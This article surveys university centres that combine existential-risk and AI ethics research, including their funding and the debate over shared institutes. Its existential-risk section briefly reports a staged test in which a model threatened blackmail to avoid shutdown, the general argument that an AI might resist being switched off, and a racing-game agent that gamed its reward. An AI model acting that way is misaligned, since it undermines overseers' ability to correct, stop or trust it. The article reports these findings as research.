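# University centres that house both existential-risk and AI ethics research

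## The two research fields and the centres that house both

Some universities house two fields that study different dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Existential-risk research studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including the loss of control over advanced AI. AI ethics studies the moral and social effects of AI, and has mostly dealt with harm that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance and officials who cannot explain what their software did. At Cambridge the two fields now share an institute. Institutes at Stanford and Toronto, and Mila in Montreal, have had ties to scholars in both fields. Oxford had a separate institute for each field until it closed one in 2024. People in both fields disagree about whether such arrangements lead to joint work.

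### What each field studies

Existential-risk research covers more than AI. Staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened in 2005 and did much to create the field, also worked on pandemics, nuclear war and the remote possibility that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describes existential risks as ways humanity could go extinct early or lose its long-term potential, so they include futures in which humanity survives but is permanently stunted. Catastrophic risk is a looser term for very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity could recover.

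One question in existential-risk research is whether a very capable AI system, working towards a goal that people gave it, would resist being switched off. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls its surroundings, so it may adopt survival and control as subgoals that nobody asked for. If it also outperforms people at most tasks, they may be unable to stop it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) illustrates the argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which sets out to make paper clips, takes resources from everything else and ends up fighting the humans who get in its way.

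AI systems have already done things that resemble some steps of the argument. Developers once rewarded an agent for collecting points in a racing game, and it learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. In a staged test that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of its models sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut it down. There is no precedent for the last step, in which a system defeats everyone who tries to stop it.

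Nobody can collect data on past human extinctions, so existential-risk researchers set bounds on probabilities, build economic models, argue philosophically and, for AI, run experiments on existing systems. Three researchers used the fossil record to set an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would wipe out humanity, and concluded that people pose the greater danger. Another FHI paper pointed out that when a risk estimate is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the theory or arithmetic may be larger than the estimate. Papers like these appeared in journals such as *Risk Analysis*, *Global Policy* and *Nature*. Sandberg recalls that AI engineers doubted there was any real science in the subject, and that FHI staff responded partly by publishing at AI conferences.

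Donors who shared the field's priorities have paid for much of its research. James Martin, who thought of this as a "make or break" century, funded FHI's first years, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Other funders included the European Research Council and a reinsurance company. But Sandberg writes that in the lean early years, staff sometimes had to do less relevant research to pay the bills.

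AI ethics usually starts from a system that people already use or soon will. *About the Institute*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, lists face recognition, voter profiling, weaponised drones and the future of employment among the institute's concerns. The institute's researchers come from philosophy, law, social science and computer science, and they hope to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics 40 years ago.

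A typical question is whether a tax agency's software picks Black taxpayers for audit more often than others. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho found that the US Internal Revenue Service was three to five times more likely to audit Black taxpayers, because of flaws in the algorithm that selected cases. According to Stanford HAI's fundraising brochure, *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI*, the agency promised to remedy the discrimination, and Ho's team built models that aim audits at high-risk cases. Such a case has records to analyse, people with a complaint and an agency that Congress can question.

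AI ethics researchers audit systems in use, read the law that applies to them, interview the people affected and argue about what fairness requires. They publish in law reviews and philosophy journals, and at computing conferences such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. In the cases covered here, much of the money came from business leaders' large gifts to universities.

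Some questions belong to both fields, such as who is accountable for a system that nobody can inspect. A taxpayer cannot contest an audit if the agency cannot find out why its software chose that return. Similarly, a researcher worried about loss of control cannot certify a system's goals if nobody can read them. Both want access to the system, a record of what it did and someone who is liable. They may differ over timing, because a court can compensate a taxpayer afterwards but could not remedy an existential catastrophe.

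Several related terms span the two fields. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and has historically focused on future, highly capable systems. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what people intend or value. AI governance is the study and design of the laws, standards and institutions that steer AI. Many institutes prefer to call work on fairness, accountability and rights "responsible AI". Older writing divides these topics into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. That division fits badly now, because Oxford's ethics institute includes safety in its mission and misalignment already occurs in systems on sale.

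The fields also compete for resources. Brookings argued in 2025 that researchers with limited resources should devote most of their effort to harms more urgent than existential risk. It based this partly on the claim that AI progress had slowed, which is now out of date, but the argument about limited resources does not depend on that claim.

### How a university research centre works

Unlike a university department, a research centre usually starts without permanent professors, its own students or degrees to teach. A donor, foundation or government funds it for a fixed number of years, the university provides its name and payroll, and the centre hires people on contracts that tend to end when the grant does.

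The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn announced Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, according to the post *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, Tallinn had given seed money and an existing Cambridge humanities centre had agreed to host CSER. The seed money bought out part of the time of CSER's acting manager, an FHI employee in Oxford.

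The host keeps a great deal of power over a centre, even a well-funded one. FHI sat inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. It was set up for three years, lasted nineteen and had around 40 staff at its peak. From 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million grant, the largest donation in the Faculty's history, went unspent. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy; one administrator counted 308 emails to release a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. He admits that his history is not unbiased, and the Faculty might well give a different account.

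A faculty or department usually has to approve a degree and admit the students, so centres tend to teach through programmes run by others. FHI gave scholarships to doctoral students in law, engineering, zoology and other subjects. Mila helps its partner universities produce master's graduates. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) worked with the computer science department and an ethics centre to add ethics material to core undergraduate courses.

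Being "affiliated with" a centre can therefore mean little. Many affiliates are paid by a department and have few or no obligations to the centre. The Cambridge membership page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, from the Centre for Science and Policy, lists research associates and "research affiliates" together. HAI opened with 200 participating faculty, according to Adams in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, and by May 2026 it claimed a network of more than 400 scholars.

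A centre's list of fellows can give a misleading picture of the research done there. The first Distinguished Fellows at Stanford's HAI included four researchers based elsewhere: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a prominent voice on the risks of superhuman AI; Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, who later warned of those risks too; and Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, a leading scholar of privacy. Counting their names would make both fields seem well represented at Stanford.

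Whole institutes can also be affiliates. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) as a collaboration of four universities, with FHI as a participant. CFI's *About the project* now names partner sites only at Imperial College London and Berkeley.

### The five cases

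The sums that universities announce need to be read as carefully as the lists of people. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) reports a gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman for an entire humanities centre, where the Institute for Ethics in AI is one occupant. When the University of Toronto announced its C$100 million gift, it explained that the money was for both the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) and a building of 750,000 square feet. In Adams's article, Stanford thanked donors for "foundational funding" but gave no figure. The only large number reported was a hope of raising more than $1 billion, which Higher Ed Dive took from *The Washington Post*.

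A centre's founding date can also depend on the source or the event counted. In 1993 Bengio founded the laboratory that became Mila, and the Université de Montréal and McGill University started the present institute in 2017. Mila (2018) dated its non-profit status to July 2017, while Mila's later account of its history gives 2018. The funding in the table (Mila, 2019) therefore paid for an expansion a quarter of a century after the laboratory opened. Oxford's ethics institute has two dates because the university announced it in June 2019 and launched it in February 2021 (Oxford Faculty of Philosophy, *Institute for Ethics in AI*).

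| University | Institute | Founded | Founding money | Field at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | CSER | Announced 2012, set up 2013 | Seed gift from Jaan Tallinn | Existential risk |
| Cambridge | CFI | 2016 | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | Both |
| Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) | 2023 | Brought together CSER, CFI and a third centre | Both |
| Stanford | HAI | 2019 | Donors' gifts, total not given at launch | AI ethics, within a general AI institute |
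| Montréal and McGill | Mila | 1993 as a laboratory, 2017 in its present form | C$80 million from Quebec and C$44 million from the research organisation CIFAR, for expansion | Neither: machine learning |
| Toronto | SRI | 2019 | Part of a C$100 million gift | AI ethics |
| Oxford | FHI | 2005, closed 2024 | £1.3 million from James Martin, 2006 to 2012 | Existential risk |
| Oxford | Institute for Ethics in AI | Announced 2019, launched 2021 | Part of a £150 million gift | AI ethics |

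The last column is a simplification. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement. HAI supported every kind of AI research from the start, and it is in the ethics column because of its founders' concerns. In Stanford HAI's *HAI at Age 2* (2021), Jonathan Levin, then dean of the business school, recalled concerns about lost jobs, biased algorithms and how software decides what people read.

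### Telling joint work from a joint address

Shared membership of a centre is weak evidence that people from the two fields work together. Most of the useful evidence comes from joint projects, shared appointments and mixed teaching.

A joint project is a funded project, paper or event that people from both fields lead. A listing by one institute is not enough. At its launch, the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) offered its centres a home "as they continue work in their respective areas", with an "umbrella structure" for collaborations that might arise. Two programmes that carry on as before under that structure do not count as a joint project. Whether a paper counts depends on each author's subject. Even a paper with one author from CSER and one from CFI may not count, because CFI also studies long-term questions and both authors may be existential-risk researchers.

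A shared appointment is a post attached to both fields, or one whose holder the institute chose to work across them. The post of CSER's first acting manager does not qualify, even though it was split between two universities under a paid arrangement, because CSER and FHI both studied existential risk. A post in a single department could qualify if the job were to study, say, legal liability for both discriminatory and catastrophic failures.

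Mixed teaching means a course in which the same students study both present harms and catastrophic risk. A master's degree with one optional module on algorithmic fairness and another on AI safety would not count unless something compulsory brought the subjects together, because every student might take only one of the two.

There are three positions in the dispute over these institutes. Some people want one institute to hold both fields because, as Cambridge researchers argued in 2019, the two keep facing the same questions and do worse by answering them separately. Sceptics say a shared institute still leaves two silos, groups that work, hire and publish almost entirely among themselves, and they cite co-authorship counts. Others want to keep the fields apart because they compete for money and attention, and the stronger field would end up setting the weaker one's priorities.

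## The case for one shared institute

Nobody has set out the whole argument for a shared institute in one place. Since about 2017 its supporters have defended parts of it, mostly in short papers about the quarrel between the two fields. Put together, and as strongly as the parts allow, it runs as follows:

1. Existential-risk research and AI ethics study connected problems, so what one field learns bears on questions in the other.
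2. Each field lacks something that the other has.
3. Researchers who meet regularly will use what the other field has, and will stop misreading it.
4. A shared institute makes people meet regularly, and does so more reliably than conferences, journals or luck.

If all four steps hold, a university that separates the fields wastes knowledge it already pays for. Most of the writing supports steps 1 and 2, some addresses step 3, and almost none addresses step 4.

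### How the problems connect

The best-known defence of step 1 is *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), a two-page paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. Stephen Cave worked at CFI, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which reported that the journal had invited the paper. They thought it a mistake to treat near-term and long-term concerns as disconnected. They argued that people who worry about the long term should care about the research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now, because these could change what happens much later, and that people who work on present harms could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning.

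The first of those reasons rests on path dependence, the tendency of early decisions about a technology to narrow later choices. Suppose a government sets up a regulator for hiring software and lets it inspect models before sale. Fifteen years later, the regulator has the staff and legal power to examine a far more capable system that might deceive its testers. If the first law had only let rejected applicants sue, there would be no such staff or power.

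Path dependence is no guide to which early decisions will matter, though, and some present harms may have little effect on the distant future. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, conceded in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that today's cases of racial bias might have limited long-term effect compared with a future AI that transforms society. Baum found it ironic that belief in human equality leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it. Those who neglect it count future lives equally and expect there to be far more of them.

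Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake. Societalists from both sides could then work together on three things. They could persuade more AI researchers to care about social effects. They could do technical research that applies to any AI system, as Dario Amodei said of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on unintended harm that he co-wrote. They could also get people with AI expertise into government, where officials would learn to handle later systems by regulating present ones.

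Baum suggests leading with present harms because AI researchers are easier to persuade about them, and he expects some of the people this attracts to become interested in long-term concerns. The plan has a practical weakness, because an AI ethics scholar could reasonably object to having their work used to recruit for another field.

The argument reached a wider audience in 2023, after *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. Huw Price, who had been academic director of both CSER and CFI, and the historian Matthew Connelly, who was then running CSER, replied in a letter that *Nature* printed in October, Price and Connelly (2023), *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. The letter is based on a longer text from July, Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*, which calls it absurd to assume that people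 cannot worry about two things at once and gives examples of links between present harms and long-term risks. If algorithms that hook people on their phones are feeding a mental health crisis, society will cope less well with every other threat. And people who follow the latest systems closely may be the first to notice that a criminal could use one to help build a weapon of mass destruction.

Price and Connelly also argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe on the Space Shuttle, while engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price and Connelly treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity.

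That principle is a good reason for somebody to study extreme risks, but a university could satisfy it without housing them with the people who study biased audits. Price came closer to the question of organisation in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a later version that he wrote alone. He argues that because money and time are finite, a "joined-up approach" is better, as it lowers the risk of "inefficient specialisation". He gives no example, but one might be two groups at the same university each paying engineers to build tools for looking inside the same model.

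### Several disagreements under two labels

Some of the distance between the fields may come from the words people use for them. Carina Prunkl was at FHI in Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at CFI in Cambridge when they examined how authors used "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the pair of words mixes up four separate choices about what to study, each a matter of degree:

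- **Capabilities:** whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study effects on society now or far into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study effects that people understand well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of any size or only very large ones.

A single case can rank differently on each scale, so calling it "near-term" can leave out most of what the scales describe. Suppose banks use existing software that marks down applicants from poor districts. The families it turns away cannot buy homes and leave less to their children, whose thinner financial records then train the next version of the software. The case is near-term in its capabilities, because the software is ordinary and already on sale, but long-term in its impacts, because the damage builds over generations. Its certainty is mixed,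 since anyone with the banks' records can measure the refusals, but the claim about grandchildren is a conjecture. Its extremity is intermediate, because the harm could be severe for millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

Values influence research priorities across all four scales. Someone who believes society should help the worst-off first will probably want to study the bank's software wherever it falls on the scales, while someone who gives future people equal weight may be interested only if the conjecture about later generations holds. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate these moral differences from factual ones, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that don't exist yet.

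Unclear labels have made people talk past one another. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticised Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, citing survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem immediately, which neither side had addressed directly.

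The best support for step 3 is that a shared institute might prevent such exchanges. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, report that in many cases the two communities "have not substantively interacted". They also report that people on both sides accept that competition pushes companies to cut corners, that firms do not take ethics seriously enough, and that strong regulation is necessary. But they think one of the deepest differences is about probability. Many researchers on the safety side expect that people will eventually build agents they cannot control, while many on the ethics side consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Weekly meetings could clear up a misreading like Etzioni's, but it is harder to see why they would, or should, close a gap of that size.

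In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) distinguish the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Two colleagues might agree on how likely a disaster is and still argue over which danger a minister should mention in a speech. A seminar helps with the estimate, but the argument over the speech is partly about money and influence. Some critics of existential-risk research also think this research takes attention from people whom AI is already hurting.

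### What each field could take from the other

Most claims that the two fields need each other concern methods. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers' interpretability tools, which help people see how a model arrives at its output, would suit the deep audits that ethics researchers call for. Ethics researchers, in turn, have experience with participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to shape it. This is one way for alignment researchers to learn the human values they want systems to follow. The paper also proposes a joint test that a model would pass only by both resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards, and treating different groups fairly.

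A University of Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, makes a similar case from the weaknesses of each approach. Work on present harms tends to be reactive. For example, racial bias in parole-scoring software became a recognised problem only after a scandal. Work on human-level AI is so abstract that it gives little guidance about what to do now. These weaknesses reflect the two sides of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they can, it is often too late to change the technology. The essay recommends studying what current research may lead to in the next 5 to 15 years, which would need both AI researchers who know what is technically plausible and people with experience of the places where the systems would be used.

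The common view that AI safety is entirely about extinction gets in the way of such exchanges, because it implies that an AI ethics scholar who doubts that risk has nothing to learn from the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh checked this view against the published research. They searched two large academic indexes, up to 1 November 2023, for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

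They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy data or outliers. Another large group, on the lack of monitoring, covered privacy violations and systems whose workings nobody can inspect, both familiar subjects in AI ethics. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests and continues older work on making machines safe. Kasirzadeh warned in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that the narrow view of the field sidelines engineers who are already fixing brittle systems.

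The review's sample skews its result somewhat, because it consists mainly of peer-reviewed papers and leaves out most preprints and all online forums, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review shows most clearly that AI safety overlaps with ordinary engineering. AI safety also overlaps with AI ethics, but less, and a professor who studies noisy data has no obvious reason to want an office next to one who studies discrimination law.

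### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they settle on a rule or policy and set aside the question of why it is right, so they can cooperate without changing their minds. Stix and Maas think it suits cases where the underlying dispute looks impossible to settle soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

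One policy area they suggest is "unaccountable perception control", the use of technology to steer what people see and believe without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose a bill would require any company or agency that does this to disclose it, open its system to auditors and name a responsible officer. An AI ethics scholar supports the bill because firms already profile citizens and nudge them in ways they never notice. An existential-risk researcher supports it because a regime with much stronger tools might make its own values permanent, an outcome that some philosophers call value lock-in. Both can sign the same letter to the legislature without accepting each other's reasons.

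If the bill's sponsor offered to exempt small companies, the existential-risk researcher might accept, because a small company is unlikely to lock in the values of a whole civilisation. The ethics scholar might refuse, because a small company can still ruin the lives of the people it profiles. Stix and Maas expect such disputes and call agreements of this kind brittle, because the parties have not worked out in advance where they stop agreeing. They also see these agreements as a stopgap, since a quick deal on one policy can cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better one. They worry most about vague agreements, such as one that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which commit nobody to anything. They therefore want agreements tied to something concrete, such as a certification scheme that specifies its tests.

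Governments have already combined the two sets of concerns. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under the word "safety". This supports Stix and Maas's claim that people can back the same measures for different reasons. It is only weak evidence for a shared institute, because officials wrote the order without first bringing the researchers into one.

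### From connected topics to people who work together

The weakest part of the argument is the step from connected topics to a shared institute. Epidemiologists and economists both study the effects of pandemics, but few people think they therefore need a joint institute. They can read each other's papers, meet at a conference or write a grant application together.

Several of the researchers cited above do not recommend a shared institute. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend conferences, workshops and journals where researchers can debate their assumptions. Stix and Maas say explicitly that the communities need not merge, and that a mixture of views is generally good for a field. Their historical examples of cooperation did not involve a shared institute either. In 1975 biologists and lawyers agreed on standards for recombinant DNA at a conference in Asilomar, California. The scientists who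 helped to bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defences were a loose community with links to politicians and Soviet colleagues. Their example of failure is nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 led to a caricature of the field, and nothing suggests that a joint institute would have prevented it.

The papers were also often written by people at different institutions. Prunkl and Whittlestone worked at different universities, as did Stix, at Eindhoven, and Maas, who was at Copenhagen for most of the writing and joined CSER near the end. Such collaboration evidently doesn't need a shared institute. The collaborators also come from a small circle. The papers by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Whittlestone, Stix and Maas, and Price and Connelly each had at least one author who worked, or had worked, at CFI or CSER, and Stix and Maas thank Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for their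 comments. People who have chosen to work near the other field are the most likely to find it useful.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives better evidence on the gap between topics and people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, collected 3,555 papers from up to July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They found that the fields share many topics, including explanations of what models do, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and ways of learning people's values, which strongly supports step 1. They then had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They checked 272 of the scores themselves and found substantial agreement with the model's.

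| What the paper does with the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it in substance | 95.4% of the total |
| Puts both fields' concerns side by side without engaging with the other's positions | 72 |
| Engages with the other field and combines the two | 59 |
| Engages in order to reject the other field's framing | 32 |

The first row looks worse than it is, because most papers on any narrow subject ignore neighbouring fields, and an author who is fixing a classifier may have no reason to discuss ethics. Still, only 59 papers bring the two fields together, though their topics have overlapped for years. A fifth of the papers in the first row deal with robustness to attack, but none of the 59 do. The 59 are mostly about values and governance, and the technical work goes on separately.

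Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only building links between research problems, not between research communities. They leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to study whether the communities can or should come together, and they list joint PhD programmes and other institutional designs among the open questions. They do expect shared problems to bring people together eventually. If they are right, steps 3 and 4 have the order backwards, and a university should pick a problem that needs both fields, hire people to work on it, and expect the community to form around the work.

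They also describe a pattern they call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the fields share a venue but run parallel sessions, with one side working on fairness and the other on alignment. This looks like unity from outside, and an institute could settle into it permanently because it is pleasant and neither field has to concede an argument.

Supporters can fairly reply that an institute does more than bring people together by chance. A director with money can restrict funding to proposals that have a leader from each field, advertise posts that require knowledge of both, and press the university for a course that combines them. A conference can do none of this. The case for a shared institute is therefore much stronger when it controls its own grants and posts than when it mainly offers a common name, and many centres control less than their websites suggest.

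### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, researchers should do more joint projects after their fields come under one institute than they did before. These projects should be in areas where the literature finds overlap, such as auditing, evaluation, governance and methods for learning people's values, and some should be technical. Papers about the divide are weak evidence, because two colleagues can write an essay on why their fields should cooperate without having done the kind of work they recommend.

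If the case for a shared institute is right, its shared appointments should each be defined by a problem, such as how to inspect a model that its developer wants to keep secret, and the people who hold them should publish for readers in both fields. The posts should also outlast the first grant. If they end when the donor's money runs out, the researchers were cooperating because they were paid to and had found little reason of their own to do so.

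The effect should be clearest in teaching, because students have no side to defend. If each field lacks something the other has, a course in only one of them leaves out material that graduates need. An institute that believes this should make some of the joint material compulsory.

Step 4 predicts that Oxford, which housed the fields in two separate institutes, produced less joint work than Cambridge, after allowing for the number of researchers at each. If the two universities produced similar amounts on that basis, or if most collaboration was between researchers at different universities, as it was for Prunkl and Whittlestone, then shared interests brought people together and the institute added little.

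## The case that a shared institute leaves the fields separate

Sceptics accept that AI ethics and existential-risk research have questions in common, but doubt that a shared institute can do much to bring the fields together. Researchers depend mostly on their field, not their current institute, for their next job, grants, places to publish and people who will vouch for their work. Sceptics therefore expect the two groups to keep working separately even in the same building.

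A philosopher on a three-year contract at a shared institute might study discrimination in welfare software while a colleague there tests advanced models for deception. They have an idea for a joint paper about auditing, but it would take a year because they would first have to agree on what counts as evidence. When their contracts end, the philosopher will apply to philosophy and law departments, whose hiring committees look for articles in journals they know. The colleague will apply to an AI company or a non-profit, where hardly anyone reads those journals. Each would do better to spend the year on a paper for their own field. This can happen even when colleagues get on well, and a director who wants the joint paper must offer something that both job markets value.

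### How AI safety built its own career path

The evidence for this mechanism is fuller on the safety side. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how people concerned with AI safety became a community and what keeps them together. They treated the community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and studied its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, describes this work as an ethnography. The 2024 study therefore relies on observing and interpreting what the community does, and it does not count how many careers follow the pattern.

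Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group and finds forums that debate how AI will shape humanity's future. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety papers posted to the same forums. By then one community has guided the student's reading, career and sense of which research matters, while the university has only provided a place for the reading group to meet.

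The community also has its own ways of deciding whom to believe. It relies heavily on trust and reputation, according to Ahmed and colleagues, and the proposed code of conduct draws on their work and tries to remedy this with rules on verification. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of the Alignment Forum, which admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, typically by posting good work on its sister site LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living is not enough. A law professor with 30 articles on algorithmic discrimination would start with no standing on the forum, as would a leading forum member in a law faculty.

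David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 why safety researchers outside universities rarely published in academic venues. They said everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that academic publishing is slow, with even the fastest conferences taking about three months.

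Much of the funding for AI safety comes from a small group of donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and a donor to FHI, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of transformative AI, including universities. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) The same donors support MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. A postdoc at a shared institute could therefore train, win grants, publish and find the next job in AI safety without any AI ethics scholar ever judging the work.

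Some researchers do cross the boundary, however. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, paid some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Ahmed's impression was that they saw it as just another grant. Transformer reports something similar about academics who study language processing. Some took up mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside models, because students wanted supervisors in it and funders wanted people to fund. So money can move researchers across a boundary, which weakens the view that institutes are powerless. But these grants drew outsiders into AI safety, and a shared institute would need money that rewarded work in both fields.

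Ahmed and colleagues explicitly leave AI ethics out of their detailed analysis, so they cannot show whether that field is equally self-contained. They also write as critics. Their article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. One of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that contributors had helped review one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that several papers had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers objected to their criticism of the computing community or their focus on power. This is evidence that ethics scholars, faced with reviewers who did not want their work, made a venue of their own, much as safety researchers had.

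### Divisions inside AI ethics

AI ethics is itself divided. Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025), in *Making problems*, observe that a computer scientist's mathematical definition of "fair" may match neither the legal meaning nor the philosophical one. In their view, AI ethics has no shared language yet, and its disciplines can stay quite separate, with a few intermediaries carrying ideas between them. A fairness researcher therefore already has to meet the standards of several disciplines, even before sharing an institute with existential-risk researchers.

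Moats and colleagues think the friction can be useful. They draw on their own project, in which people from sociology, law, philosophy, computer science and anthropology tried to map the field of AI ethics. Disagreements changed the project at four points, from framing the problem to presenting the results, and they believe this improved it. One team's reflection on its own work cannot show how often such friction helps, but it does show that people can work together while their home disciplines judge them differently. But the team had a joint project to argue about, which a shared institute doesn't automatically provide.

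### Counting who writes with whom

The numerical evidence that the fields are separate comes mainly from one study. Dani Roytburg, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Beck Miller, of Emory University, released *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* in December 2025. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences were about machine learning, five were about language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems.

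One study used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to find papers, and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then classified each paper as mainly about safety or ethics, based on its title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of keywords it matched from both lists. They classed papers scoring 1 as "pure" safety (2,874 papers), those scoring 0 as "pure" ethics (2,959), and those in between as "mixed" (609). They scored each author the same way, across all of that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 authors, and linked any two who had written together.

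Homophily is the share of links in such a network that join people from the same group. The last column of the table shows the homophily expected if the same number of links joined people in these fields at random.

| Links counted | Same field, observed | Same field, random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 83.1% | 51% |
| Links involving a safety author | 73.5% | 38% |
| Links involving an ethics author | 68.2% | 29% |

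It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a link between the fields counts against safety and again against ethics, but only once in the total. The three figures fit together if every cross-field link is matched by about 2.77 safety-safety links and 2.14 ethics-ethics links:

- Safety: 2.77 ÷ (2.77 + 1) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 2.14 ÷ (2.14 + 1) = 68.2%
- Overall: (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

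Of all the link ends in the network, 55.3% belong to safety authors and 44.7% to ethics authors. If the ends were paired at random, about 51% of links (0.553² + 0.447²) would connect authors in the same field, and the other 49% would cross fields. In the real network, 16.9% of links cross fields, about a third of the share expected at random.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile.

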